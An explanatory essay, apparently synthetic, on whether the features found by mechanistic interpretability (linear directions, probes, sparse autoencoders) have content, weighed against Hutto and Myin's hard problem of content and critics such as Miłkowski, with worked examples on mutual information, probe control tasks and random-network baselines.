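# The Hard Problem of Content and Neural Network Features

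## What are neural network features, and what is content?

A feature of a neural network is a pattern of activation inside the network that researchers single out and label by what it responds to or what it does. They have labelled features for the Golden Gate Bridge, the sentiment of a film review, the latitude of a city and the contents of a square on a game board. This research is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Researchers usually describe features as representations, saying that one direction of activation represents sentiment and another represents the bridge.

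Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin hold that a state can covary reliably with something in the world and still have no content, that is, nothing that could be true or false. Their "hard problem of content" is to explain how such states could come to have content. Whether their argument applies to neural networks depends on what a feature is mathematically and on what philosophers mean by content.

### Activations and directions

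A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. In a language model, the input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and the output is a probability for every possible next token. Most current language models are transformers, in which each token has its own list of numbers and each layer adds its results to those numbers. This running total is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes it as the channel through which the parts of the network exchange information.

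A list of d numbers is a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow in d-dimensional space. Researchers first tried to label single numbers in the list, or neurons. But a single neuron often responds strongly to several seemingly unrelated things, so researchers turned to directions in the space. The projection of an activation vector h onto a direction φ of length one is their dot product, φ·h, which is found by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. For example, if h = (2, 1) and φ = (0.6, 0.8), the projection is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. If φ is the direction for "plural", then 2 is the strength of that feature at this token. Adding three units of φ to h gives (3.8, 3.4) and raises the projection to 5. A feature that corresponds to a direction in this way is called a linear feature.

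The idea that networks work with such features is the linear representation hypothesis. It owes its present currency to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), in which Nelson Elhage and colleagues proposed that directions represent features. On the strong version every feature that a network uses is linear, and an activation vector is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions:

h(x) ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

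Here x is the input and each α is the strength of one feature on that input. On the weak version, only some features are linear.

The sum may have far more terms than the space has dimensions, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. At most d directions in a d-dimensional space can all be perpendicular to one another, but when d is large, many more can be nearly perpendicular, and features interfere only a little if few are active at once. As a result, the best direction for reading a feature may differ from the direction in which the network writes it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) illustrates this with features for "cat" and "happy" whose directions are not perpendicular. To put numbers on it, suppose the network writes "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (0.6, 0.8). Projecting onto (1, 0) then gives the amount of "cat" plus 0.6 times the amount of "happy". Taking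 the dot product with (1, −0.75) instead gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", which recovers the cat feature exactly.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, though it grants that single directions approximate some features well. The best-known exceptions are circles. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that activations in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B place the days of the week in order around a circle, and the months likewise. A circle suits calendar arithmetic because it keeps Sunday next to Monday, whereas a straight line would put them at opposite ends. By intervening on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the researchers also found evidence that the models'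 answers to calendar arithmetic questions depend on them. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) list other shapes, including spirals for numbers and concentric layers for a token's position in a sequence.

Researchers disagree about how much the circles undermine the original hypothesis. Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), conceded that the hypothesis had combined two claims, first that features are one-dimensional and second that they add and scale as vectors do. A circle in a plane contradicts only the first claim, and Olah thinks the second is the one that matters. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) goes further and presents results in which ordered circles emerge when one-dimensional features are compressed and reconstructed.

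Lee and colleagues argue that "is the hypothesis true?" is not yet a well-defined question, because the answer varies with the model, the layer, the property and the dataset. Their most telling case is a small model that researchers trained on records of the board game Othello. When the researchers tried to read the colour of each piece, black or white, linearly from the activations, they succeeded only 62 to 75 percent of the time. When they instead labelled each piece "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy on the same network reached 99 percent.

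### How researchers find and test features

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations without changing the network. They run sentences through the network, record the activations h at one layer, and label each sentence for the property of interest, such as whether its subject is singular or plural. Then they fit a vector w and a constant b so that w·h + b is positive for plurals and negative for singulars, and test the probe on sentences they held back.

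A sparse autoencoder does not need such marking. It is a second network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Training minimises the squared distance between the original vector and the rewritten one, plus a penalty that grows with the number of directions used. Researchers label the directions afterwards, typically by looking for what the texts that activate each one have in common. One of Anthropic's dictionaries yielded 13 million features.

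In an intervention, researchers change an activation h and observe the effect on the output. Adding cφ to h, for some positive number c, strengthens the feature φ, and subtracting (φ·h)φ from h removes it. When Anthropic's researchers strengthened the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model wrote more about the bridge.

### Covariation and mutual information

What a successful probe establishes is contested, but at the least it finds covariation, which is statistical dependence between two states. Two variables X and Y are independent if p(x, y) = p(x)p(y) for every pair of values, so that learning one leaves the odds on the other where they were. If the equation fails for some pair, X and Y covary, and each carries information about the other. Mutual information measures how much:

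I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of values with non-zero probability. Mutual information is the average number of bits by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. It is zero when the variables are independent and positive otherwise. Engels and colleagues use it to test whether a two-dimensional feature is really a pair of independent one-dimensional ones.

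Suppose that half of all sentences have plural subjects, and that a feature is either on or off. If the feature is on for all the plurals and nothing else, it carries one bit of information about the subject's grammatical number. If it is on for 90 percent of the plurals and 10 percent of the singulars, it carries about 0.53 bits. A feature that is on for 10 percent of the plurals and 90 percent of the singulars also carries about 0.53 bits, so mutual information does not distinguish a fairly good detector of plurals from a terrible one. Mutual information is also symmetrical. The subject's number carries as much information about the feature as the feature carries about the number, though nobody thinks that a plural noun represents an activation.

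### Vehicle, content and error

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the physical or computational state that carries a content, from the content itself. If someone writes "the keys are missing" in ink, the vehicle is a set of marks on paper. The same content could be carried by chalk marks or by a French sentence. The content's truth conditions are the way things must be for it to be true, which in this case means that the keys must be missing. Philosophers often speak more broadly of correctness or accuracy conditions, since a map or a visual experience can be more or less accurate without being simply true or false.

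*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) applies the distinction between vehicle and content to neural networks. The vehicle might be a neuron or a direction in activation space, and the content would be the object, property or state of affairs that it represents. The paper adds that talk of "features" tends to hide how different these contents could be. For example, the concept *Paris* differs from the proposition that Paris is the capital of France, because only the proposition can be true or false. "Golden Gate Bridge" alone is likewise neither true nor false, so a feature with that label could be right or wrong only if its activation amounted to something like a claim, for instance that the present text concerns the bridge.

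If a state is true only when things are a certain way, it can also be false, which is why philosophers usually treat the possibility of error as the mark of content. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the example of a state in a frog's nervous system that flies cause, but that a bee occasionally causes too. If the state's content is whatever causes it, then its content is *fly or bee*. The frog can never be wrong on this theory, because whatever causes an apparent error becomes part of the content. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) treats this difficulty, known as Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem, as one that any theory of representation has to face.

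The same requirement appears in work on neural networks. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) includes the possibility of misrepresentation among its conditions on representation, and gives the example of a network that compares shapes by a procedure that almost always works. On some inputs the shapes differ, but the network enters the internal state that normally goes with "the two shapes are the same" and outputs the wrong answer. According to the paper, it is natural to say that this state misrepresents the shapes, and perhaps that the misrepresentation explains the wrong output. This is a natural way to talk, but it does not yet settle what in the network makes the description correct.

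### Features and their labels

Machine-learning researchers commonly say that a direction represents a property when they can decode the property from it. Millière and Buckner observe that researchers often use the term more loosely, for any activation pattern that correlates with something in the input or mediates between layers. The word "feature" is also ambiguous. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay on the vehicle–content distinction, collects examples from two founding papers of the field. These papers sometimes use "feature" for parts of the network, with weights connecting them, and sometimes for things that neurons respond to, such as the colour red or a dog's snout.

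Formal definitions of "feature" also differ. Lee and colleagues use the word for a concept or relation in the input that researchers try to measure or manipulate inside the network. Engels and colleagues define a feature as a function from inputs to numbers or vectors. Barez and colleagues define it as a geometric structure in the network's activation space whose activation predicts the presence or expression of a concept and is causally relevant to it. It is safest to keep "feature" for the pattern inside the network and "label" for the property that researchers attach to it, because using one word for both lets a writer move from the pattern to the property without defending that step.

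A thermometer illustrates that step. In a sealed glass tube of mercury with no markings, the height of the column covaries with the temperature of the bulb. If the tube hangs in direct sun, the column rises higher than it would in the shade, but nothing has gone wrong. Once someone engraves a scale on the glass and labels it "air temperature," the reading in the sun is an error because it is higher than the air temperature, even though the mercury behaves just as it did before.

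A researcher who labels a direction in a network "plural" has added a description to it. Suppose the direction is strongly active on a sentence whose subject is singular. The feature may have the content that the subject is plural, in which case that content is false. Or the direction may respond to a less tidy class of sentences, which "plural" describes only approximately. The question is whether anything about the network itself, such as how later layers depend on the feature or the training that produced it, makes "plural" the feature's content as well as our description of it.

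If a network's features have content, that would not mean that the network understands anything or is conscious. Cognitive scientists routinely ascribe content to early stages of visual processing that nobody is aware of. Belief also requires more than content. Millière and Buckner cite a proposal by Daniel Herrmann and Ben Levinstein on which an internal state of a language model counts as belief-like only if it tracks the truth, is consistent with the model's other such states, can be decoded by the same method across different topics, and guides the model's output. A feature for plural subjects could have truth conditions and meet almost none of these conditions.

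## What is the hard problem of content?

Hutto and Myin set out the problem in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), which argues against a common assumption in cognitive science, that all minds work by storing and transforming internal states with content. Enactivists explain cognition mainly by how an organism interacts with its surroundings, though many allow some internal representations. Hutto and Myin call their version radical because they hold that the basic forms of cognition involve no content. Much of their case rests on a claim about information, which a reader can accept without accepting the rest of enactivism.

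Hutto and Myin use "content" in a fairly undemanding sense. In a debate in the comments on Gualtiero Piccinini's blog post *Radicalizing Enactivism? Not Yet*, Hutto quoted the preface to their book: "there is content wherever there are conditions of satisfaction". Having accuracy conditions would therefore be enough for something to have content.

### The argument from covariation

Pietro Salis (2022), in *The given and the hard problem of content*, reconstructs the argument in detail. In outline it goes like this:

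1. A naturalist may explain content only by things and relations that are scientifically respectable.
2. Information, in the scientifically respectable sense, is covariation.
3. A state with content has truth conditions, or at least conditions under which it is accurate.
4. Covarying with something does not give a state any such conditions.
5. Therefore a state can carry information about something without having any content about it.

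Hutto and Myin borrow their standard for a respectable explanation from the philosopher Michael Wheeler, who calls it the Muggle constraint, after the word for non-magical people in the Harry Potter books. An explanation meets the constraint if everything it appeals to is "wholly nonmagical". Salis remarks that this rule is lenient. It forbids spooky entities but does not require anyone to reduce psychology to physics.

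They also define information minimally, saying that one thing's being F carries information about another thing's being H if the two "covary lawfully, or reliably enough". They take their examples from Pierre Jacob, who says that a fingerprint carries information about the person who left it, and the number of rings in a tree trunk about the tree's age. Nobody doubts that this relation exists or that scientists rely on it.

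The argument depends mostly on the claim that covariation does not supply truth conditions. A tree in a temperate climate usually adds one ring a year, so the number of its rings covaries with its age. According to Hutto and Myin, it does not follow that the rings convey anything true about the age, or the age about the rings. Suppose a dry spell interrupts one summer's growth and the tree adds two rings that year, so that it has eighty-one rings after eighty years. If a forester counts them and says the tree is eighty-one, only the forester has made a mistake, because the tree was just responding to the weather.

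Smoke is a harder case, because people do say that smoke means fire. Paul Grice called this natural meaning, and one mark of it is that it cannot be false. If there is no fire, then the smoke did not mean fire, and somebody merely took it to. The sentence "there is a fire" can be false because it still means that there is a fire even when there is none. *An Enactive-Ecological Approach to Information and Uncertainty* (2020) makes the same distinction between smoke that indicates fire and smoke that says there is fire.

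Requiring a stricter or looser covariation does not explain how a feature can be in error. If the covariation must be perfect, there are no exceptions and so no errors, and if it only has to be reliable enough, there are exceptions but nothing in the covariation makes them errors. The feature in the earlier example was on for most plural subjects and a few singular ones. The singular subjects that activate it are part of how it covaries with number, so the standard that it should have stayed off for them has to come from something other than the covariation.

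Marcin Miłkowski, in *The Hard Problem of Content* (2015), is among the sharpest critics of Hutto and Myin, yet he reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. Covariation is symmetrical, and it is also reflexive, since everything covaries with itself. Representation need not be either. A portrait of the king, for instance, is not a portrait of itself. Miłkowski adds, following Franz Brentano, that a relation holds only between things that exist, whereas people can think about things that do not. If content were only a relation between a vehicle and its target, false content would be impossible. This objection applies to any theory that takes covariation, resemblance or causal control alone to be enough for content.

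Salis finds an earlier version of the argument in Wilfrid Sellars, who held in 1956 that responding reliably to the world is not enough for knowledge of it. Iron rusts in wet places and not in dry ones, so in a minimal sense it sorts places into two classes. A parrot might squawk "that's red" whenever it saw something red, without understanding what follows from a thing's being red. For Sellars, a response becomes a claim only within a practice of giving and asking for reasons. This thesis is stronger and more contestable than the one about covariation, though Hutto and Myin reach a similar position.

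### Why "carrying information" suggests a message

Hutto and Myin think the usual vocabulary makes the gap easy to overlook. Cognitive scientists write of systems that extract, retrieve, pick up and store information, verbs that would suit a letter, which contains a message its recipient can read. A state that carries information in the covariation sense contains no message, and the information is only a fact about how often the state occurs together with something else.

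The two senses are very close in the early work of Fred Dretske, whose theory Hutto and Myin regard as the best of its kind. In 1981 Dretske described the information in a signal as what we can learn from it, and wrote that signals tell us truly about other states of affairs. Both phrases imply someone who learns or listens. A detective can learn from a fingerprint that the butler was in the library, but the detective already has the concepts of butler and library. Hutto and Myin similarly read indication as a relation between a sign, a state of affairs and a user for whom the sign indicates that state of affairs, whereas covariation relates only the first two.

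In the debate beneath Piccinini's post, Cameron Buckner objected that this is unfair to Dretske, because Dretske explained in 1986 why indication needs no interpreter and never took bare information to be the content of a thought. Hutto answered that little depends on what Dretske originally had in mind. He would welcome general agreement that covariation is not content, provided that nobody quietly reverses the concession later in the argument ("No take backs").

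One way to keep to that agreement is to replace "carries information" with "covaries" and check whether the conclusion still follows. For example, someone might say that a feature carries the information that the subject is plural, and that later layers read this information to produce "are" instead of "is". After the replacement, the feature covaries with plural subjects, and later layers respond to it in a way that makes "are" more probable. This may well be true and worth knowing about the network. But the clause "that the subject is plural" is gone, so the statement no longer suggests that the feature has content that could be true or false.

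### The dilemma and radical enactivism

Anyone who wants to explain content by information faces a dilemma. If information is covariation, it is naturalistically respectable but has no truth conditions, so content remains unexplained. If information has truth conditions from the start, the theorist has assumed the content that needed explaining. Hutto and Myin consider a way out on which content is real and irreducible to covariation, but systematically connected with it in a way that future physics or metaphysics will reveal. They see no good reason to expect this, and conclude that one must give up either explanatory naturalism or the idea that basic minds have content.

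There is a case for giving up explanatory naturalism. Hutto mentions that one can treat representation as a primitive notion of psychology, as Tyler Burge does, and argue that the success of the science justifies it. Miłkowski, himself a naturalist, likewise points out that scientists may use a notion in their explanations before anyone has explained it. Experimenters, for example, rely on objective measurement without first giving a theory of it. Hutto and Myin would rather keep explanatory naturalism and give up content.

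Hutto and Myin give up content only for basic cognition. In a review of their second book, *Evolving Enactivism*, Evan Thompson (2018) explains that basic cognition means all cognitive activity except what involves public language and cultural symbol systems. It includes much of what people do, as well as what other animals do. One of Hutto and Myin's examples is the female cricket, which finds a mate by moving towards a male's song. Her internal states respond reliably to the song and cause her to move, and they evolved because they do both. Hutto and Myin see no need for a further state that represents where the male is. They still think the cricket is directed at something, in a contentless way that they call Ur-intentionality.

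Without content, there are no vehicles of content, as Hutto, Kirchhoff and Myin (2014) insist in *Extensive enactivism*. A network feature without content would still be a direction in activation space, with measurable strength and observable effects, but it would not be the vehicle of a representation.

Philosophers disagree about how much cognition can be explained in this way. Hutto and Myin emphasize the robots that Rodney Brooks built in the 1980s, which moved around and avoided obstacles without consulting an internal map. Piccinini replies that explanations of this kind have never scaled up to sophisticated abilities, such as some animals' ability to store food in thousands of places and find it again. Mohan Matthen, in *Critical Notice of Hutto and Myin Radicalizing Enactivism*, adds that Brooks's machines store no information, whereas even the sea hare, an ancient animal with about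 20,000 neurons, learns from experience and retains what it has learned. Hutto describes the wider programme as a wager that only long research can settle, but the claim about covariation does not depend on the outcome.

Hutto also said, in his replies to Piccinini, that the book is not even an attempt at a "knock-down argument" against representationalism, and that the hard problem serves to make "a conditional point". If nobody has a working theory of content, then nobody can dismiss enactivism on the ground that cognition must consist in processing contentful information. This shifts the burden of proof, but somebody may still produce such a theory.

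Hutto and Myin also accept that people have thoughts that are true or false. *Evolving Enactivism* traces such thoughts to sociocultural practices, both in the history of the species and in each child's development. Creatures without content can already attend to one another, imitate one another and regulate what they attend to together. They acquire content when they come to share public symbols and, above all, a practice of making claims, in which they represent things as being a certain way regardless of what anyone says about them. One objection is that people would already need contentful thoughts to take part in such a practice. Hutto and Satne (2015), in *The natural origins of content*, reply that a mind can be directed at the world without having content. Myin and van den Herik (2020), in *A twofold tale of one mind*, stress that contentful thinking is another skilled activity, one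 that requires a particular kind of social setting, and not a second mind added to the first.

### Did anyone rely on covariation alone?

Miłkowski thinks the problem has already been solved, and he subtitled his paper "Solved (Long Ago)". He says no current theory in naturalized semantics, the project of explaining meaning in scientific terms, holds that covariation alone constitutes content. The theories draw on other relations too, and he accuses Hutto and Myin of neglecting two of them.

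He calls one of these relations structural similarity. A street map resembles a city in the arrangement of its parts, and someone can use it to plan a route they have never walked. A light that comes on whenever a car enters the city covaries with a single fact and can't be used for that kind of reasoning. The other relation, control information, concerns the difference a state makes to the system that receives it. Miłkowski imagines a lamp that goes off to signal that his stereo is off. The lamp has only two states, but it can affect any number of his later choices. A computer display can be in vastly more states than the lamp, yet a blind user who has no screen reader will act the same way whatever it shows.

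Yet Miłkowski does not believe that these relations are enough for content either, even when a state has all of them. He thinks the state also needs a function. On the theory Dretske developed in the 1980s, a state represents that something is the case if it has the function of indicating it. When the state malfunctions, it no longer indicates anything, but it keeps its function, so there is something it fails to do. Miłkowski takes this to explain how a representation can be false, and concludes that Dretske solved the hard problem at least in principle, whatever other faults his theory has.

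The two sides agree, as Salis points out, that covariation alone is not enough for content, but they disagree about whether adding function is enough. Hutto told Buckner that the book defends two claims, that covariation does not constitute any kind of content and that covariation plus selection does not either. Miłkowski is right that hardly anyone needed to be told the first. Whether his solution works depends on the second, which Hutto and Myin defend by arguing that a biological function can fail without anything being false.

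Matthen grants that covariation is not content, but denies that content requires some "meatier" kind of information. Suppose that Sally believes p and also believes that if p then q, and that each belief covaries with the fact that would make it true. These covariations don't ensure that she will go on to believe q. If she does, and generally moves from belief to belief in this way, then her mind treats its states according to the logic of the information they carry, and Matthen holds that this gives them content. The information is still covariation, and the states have content because of the system they belong to. He extends this to vision, where a face-recognition area responds to circles, lines and an oval when they are arranged as a face, but not when they are arranged differently.

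This adds something to covariation and does not obviously break the Muggle constraint, but it is less clear that it accounts for error. Suppose p is not the case, but Sally is in the state that usually covaries with it. She will infer q as smoothly as ever, so the orderliness of her inferences does not explain why the state is false rather than merely an exception to the usual pattern. Matthen favours a teleosemantic view of the relevant information, although he regards that as a side issue here. Functions may matter more to his account than he acknowledges.

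### Explaining with content and explaining content

Matteo Colombo argued that there is compelling reason to posit representations in the brain because they help explain central cases of compliance with social norms in a way that nothing else does. Hutto and Myin (2014), in *Neural representations not needed*, replied that his argument had no substance and complained that the debate mixes up explanatory and constitutive claims. The hard problem concerns constitutive claims, which are about what makes a brain state a representation at all, rather than explanatory claims about whether a behaviour is best understood by supposing that the brain contains representations.

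Hutto and Myin also object to attempts to avoid the problem by weakening the requirements for content. In their view, such attempts yield either a non-standard kind of content or none, which leaves the theory either unfit for its purpose or empty. They add that citing established scientific practice or the possibility of manipulating and controlling neural states does not help. Colombo answered by clarifying which type of neural representationalism he had meant.

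The distinction between the two kinds of claim is sound, but it can also be used against Hutto and Myin. Biologists had good evidence for genes decades before anyone knew their chemistry. If explanations of behaviour needed content as explanations of heredity needed genes, we would have reason to believe in content before anyone could say what constitutes it, and the lack of an account of content would not show that basic minds have none. Hutto and Myin resist the comparison because they think content adds nothing to the explanations in which it appears. They need a separate argument for that, since the hard problem does not establish it.

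### The universal-acid objection

Miłkowski accuses Hutto and Myin of a double standard. They deny content to basic minds because there is no naturalistic account of truth conditions for them, yet they allow it in language, where the account is no better. If covariation cannot yield truth conditions in a frog, it is not obvious why it could in a human community. Alfred Tarski formally defined truth for formalized languages, but stressed that his definition does not work for natural ones. We can say that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, but Miłkowski thinks we can do the same for simple perceptual states. A consistent standard would then either restore content to basic minds or remove it from language too. Removing it from language leads to semantic nihilism, the view that nothing is ever true or false, which nobody can argue for without treating it as true.

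Piccinini draws the same conclusion when he says the argument "proves too much". Hutto and Myin also attribute the objection to Alksnis and Shapiro. They describe it as the charge that the hard problem is a universal acid, meaning that if it defeats any naturalistic theory of content, it defeats them all, including Hutto and Myin's own.

Hutto and Myin reply in *Evolving Enactivism* that a problem can be insoluble with some resources and soluble with others. They say that a theory cannot explain content using only covariation, structural similarity and biological function, but that a theory of content's social origins can also draw on anthropology, developmental and comparative psychology, and social neuroscience. They justify this wider range by what they call relaxed naturalism. Strict naturalists want to reduce content to something a more basic science describes. Relaxed naturalists hold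 that philosophy and science constrain each other without either reducing to the other, and they aim for a plausible, empirically informed sketch of how content arose. Hutto and Satne therefore want philosophers to explain where content comes from instead of asking how to reduce it.

This clears Hutto and Myin of inconsistency, but it does not show that the additional resources are enough. Suppose a child calls a dog a cat and the neighbours correct her. Their correction is also behaviour that covaries with circumstances, so a sceptic will ask what makes the child's word false and not just unwelcome to the neighbours. Hutto and Myin appeal to norms by which speakers, in a phrase they take from Huw Price, bind themselves "to standards beyond themselves". This describes what the theory needs better than it explains how anyone came to have such norms. Thompson says more bluntly that they have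 offered "a proposal for an account" and have not explained how public symbol systems could begin without prior mental contents.

Relaxed naturalism also makes the original dilemma less threatening to rival accounts of content. Salis observes that social norms are not spooky, so an account of content in terms of them satisfies the Muggle constraint without any reduction. But biological functions are not spooky either. Since Hutto and Myin have given up the demand for reduction in their own case, they cannot reasonably impose it on their rivals. They have to show instead that functions supply the wrong kind of norm, as they try to do.

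### A weak reading and a strong one

On a weak reading of the argument, covariation alone cannot give a state content. The tree ring and smoke examples support this well, and Miłkowski, Matthen and Buckner all accept it. The numbered premises do not establish the strong reading, on which no naturalistic account of content can work. The premises equate scientifically respectable information with covariation, but they don't rule out a naturalist using something besides covariation, and critics have named several candidates. Hutto and Myin themselves reject the strong reading, since it would rule out their own account of where content comes from.

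Their considered position lies in between. They hold that covariation, structural similarity and biological function are not enough to account for content, even in combination, but that social practices are. They therefore need an argument about each of those resources, especially function, because function at least comes with a difference between success and failure.

Piccinini suspects that the dispute becomes "merely verbal" at this point. If Hutto and Myin reserve the word "representation" for states with the properties of language, cognitive scientists can go on as before and call theirs "schmepresentations". Hutto replies that he and Myin require only correctness conditions of some kind, and that whether a state has any is not a question about words. The reply is fair, but much ordinary use of the word is compatible with their view. If a researcher says that a direction represents sentiment,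 and means only that it covaries with the sentiment of the text and affects the output, Hutto and Myin need not disagree.

A researcher who means that the direction can be wrong about a film review is claiming more than covariation. On the weak reading, covariation does not support this further claim, but the weak reading does not refute it either. Someone who accepts everything said about tree rings can still argue that a feature differs from a tree ring because later layers use it, or because training preserved it for tracking sentiment. Hutto and Myin would have to answer with an argument about use or selection, since both sides already agree about covariation.

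## Do probes and feature dictionaries find anything beyond covariation?

Researchers find most features by decoding activations with probes or sparse autoencoders, which shows how the activations vary with inputs. This covariation could still be evidence of content if decodable information had something that tree rings lack, so it matters what these methods' scores measure.

### A feature for rain

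Suppose researchers label a feature "rain" and test it on 1,000 passages, of which 100 are about rain. The feature is active on 90 of those 100 passages (90 percent) and on 45 of the other 900 (5 percent). A third of the 135 passages on which it is active are not about rain.

To find how much information the feature carries, write H(p) for the uncertainty, in bits, about something that has probability p:

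H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The mutual information is the uncertainty about whether the feature is active, minus the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the topic:

I = H(0.135) − [0.1 × H(0.9) + 0.9 × H(0.05)] ≈ 0.571 − 0.305 ≈ 0.27 bits

Without the feature, the uncertainty about whether a passage is about rain is H(0.1), or roughly 0.47 bits. The feature therefore removes a little more than half of that uncertainty.

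The rest is noise, to which both the 45 activations without rain and the 10 passages about rain that leave the feature off contribute. Researchers would call the first group false positives, but that term presupposes a test that somebody wants the feature to pass. Suppose all 45 passages turn out to be about garden sprinklers, and no other passage in the collection is. Under the label "rain or sprinklers", the same feature is active on 135 of 145 passages and on nothing else, and it carries about 0.52 bits of information about whether a passage belongs to this wider class. If the best label were the one with the highest mutual information, "rain or sprinklers" would be better than "rain", and the 45 activations would no longer count as mistakes, even though the network had not changed. This is the same disjunction problem as in the frog example, with sprinklers in place of the bee.

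The number of apparent mistakes also depends on which passages the researchers use. In a collection where half the passages are about rain, a feature with the same two rates would carry 0.62 bits, and only about 5 percent of its activations would occur without rain. Treating one collection as the right one because it resembles the network's training data would rely on the network's history, which is something other than covariation.

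### What a probe can learn by itself

When probing became popular in the late 2010s, researchers often took a high score as evidence that a network had encoded the property. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether the probe might instead have learned the task on its own. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to assign each word in a sentence one of 45 part-of-speech tags. They then created a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag that it kept wherever it occurred, so "cat" might always be tagged as a preposition. Nothing in ELMo's training would have led it to organise its activations around these tags, so a probe could produce them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

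A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real tags and 71.2 percent on the random ones. A more flexible probe, a small neural network with one hidden layer, scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the flexible one. The extra flexibility raised accuracy on the real tags by a tenth of a point and made the probe much better at memorising the random ones. When they shrank the flexible probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, its selectivity rose to 16.6 points and its accuracy on the real tags hardly changed.

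The control also complicated a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 versus 96.6 percent), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 versus 26.0 points). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which helps probes predict both real and random tags.

Others accepted the need for a baseline but objected to this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that real parts of speech depend on context, since "love" can be a noun or a verb, whereas the control task gives each word a single fixed tag. The best way to solve such a task is pure memorisation, so it bears little resemblance to natural language. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit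 the correct labels to someone who already has the activations. This number also takes the probe's complexity into account, so a probe that has to memorise scores badly however accurate it is.

Control tasks are still in use, and some results hold up under strict ones. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed when patched into another run. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well from a state's position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes outscored their controls. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1, the average margin was 0.284 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.263 in a 7-billion-parameter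 Qwen model.

High selectivity shows that the activations and the property are regularly connected, and that the connection is simple enough for a limited probe to find. Barez and colleagues take this to show that the activations genuinely encode the property. It does rule out an artefact of the probe, but the connection is still only covariation. Tree rings would pass the same test, because a very simple rule relates the number of rings to the tree's age, and no simple rule relates it to ages assigned at random to each ring count.

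### Properties that the task never needed

A probe can be selective and still find information that the network did not need for its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained some networks only on pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so that tense could not help with any judgement, and trained the same kinds of network on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs for comparison. Then they probed both for tense, using a separate set of sentences in which guessing would be right half the time. In one typical design, the probe reached 82.8 percent on the network trained only on past-tense pairs and 82.9 percent on the other. The results for singular and plural subjects and objects were similar.

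Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which were the product of earlier training on large amounts of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started with random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy for tense in the same design fell from about 82 to 61 percent on the full task. The probe still scored almost the same where tense was useless (63.1 percent) as where it was useful (63.8 percent).

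They also built a fully controlled artificial task. The network had to determine whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. The researchers inserted a *c* at a random place in half of the strings, which had no bearing on the answer. A probe of the network's activations could still detect, well above chance, whether a string contained a *c*. Networks with smaller internal vectors kept less of this information, which suggests that networks with spare capacity retain much of their input by default.

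Ravichander and colleagues conclude that a probe shows only that something correlated with the property is present, and does not identify it or show whether the network relies on it. Whether a feature that the task never needed could still have a function depends on how one understands selection. Covariation does not distinguish needed features from unneeded ones, because both can have the same mutual information with the property.

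### Labels for random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found regions of its brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. They had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the effect in BERT, a language model, with all its weights replaced by random numbers. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some measures of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance. A statistical correction deals with the correlations. According to the paper, the harder cases are effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than in a randomised network.

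In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues found such a case in sparse autoencoders. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made random versions of each by replacing the trained weights with noise of the same mean and variance. They trained sparse autoencoders on both kinds of network and sampled 100 features from each dictionary. A language model labeled each feature from examples of text that activated it, then tried to use the label to tell which texts activated the feature. In the larger models, labels for features from random networks did about as well as those from trained ones, though the gap was wider in the smallest models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where every occurrence of a word received a new random vector.

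A random network scrambles its input but does not erase the differences within it. If "rain" and "cheese" enter as different vectors, they will usually still differ several layers later, so a sparse autoencoder can find a direction for each. Heap and colleagues show in small artificial models that random layers can preserve the sparse structure of their input and perhaps amplify it, but they leave open whether preservation or amplification explains the result in language models.

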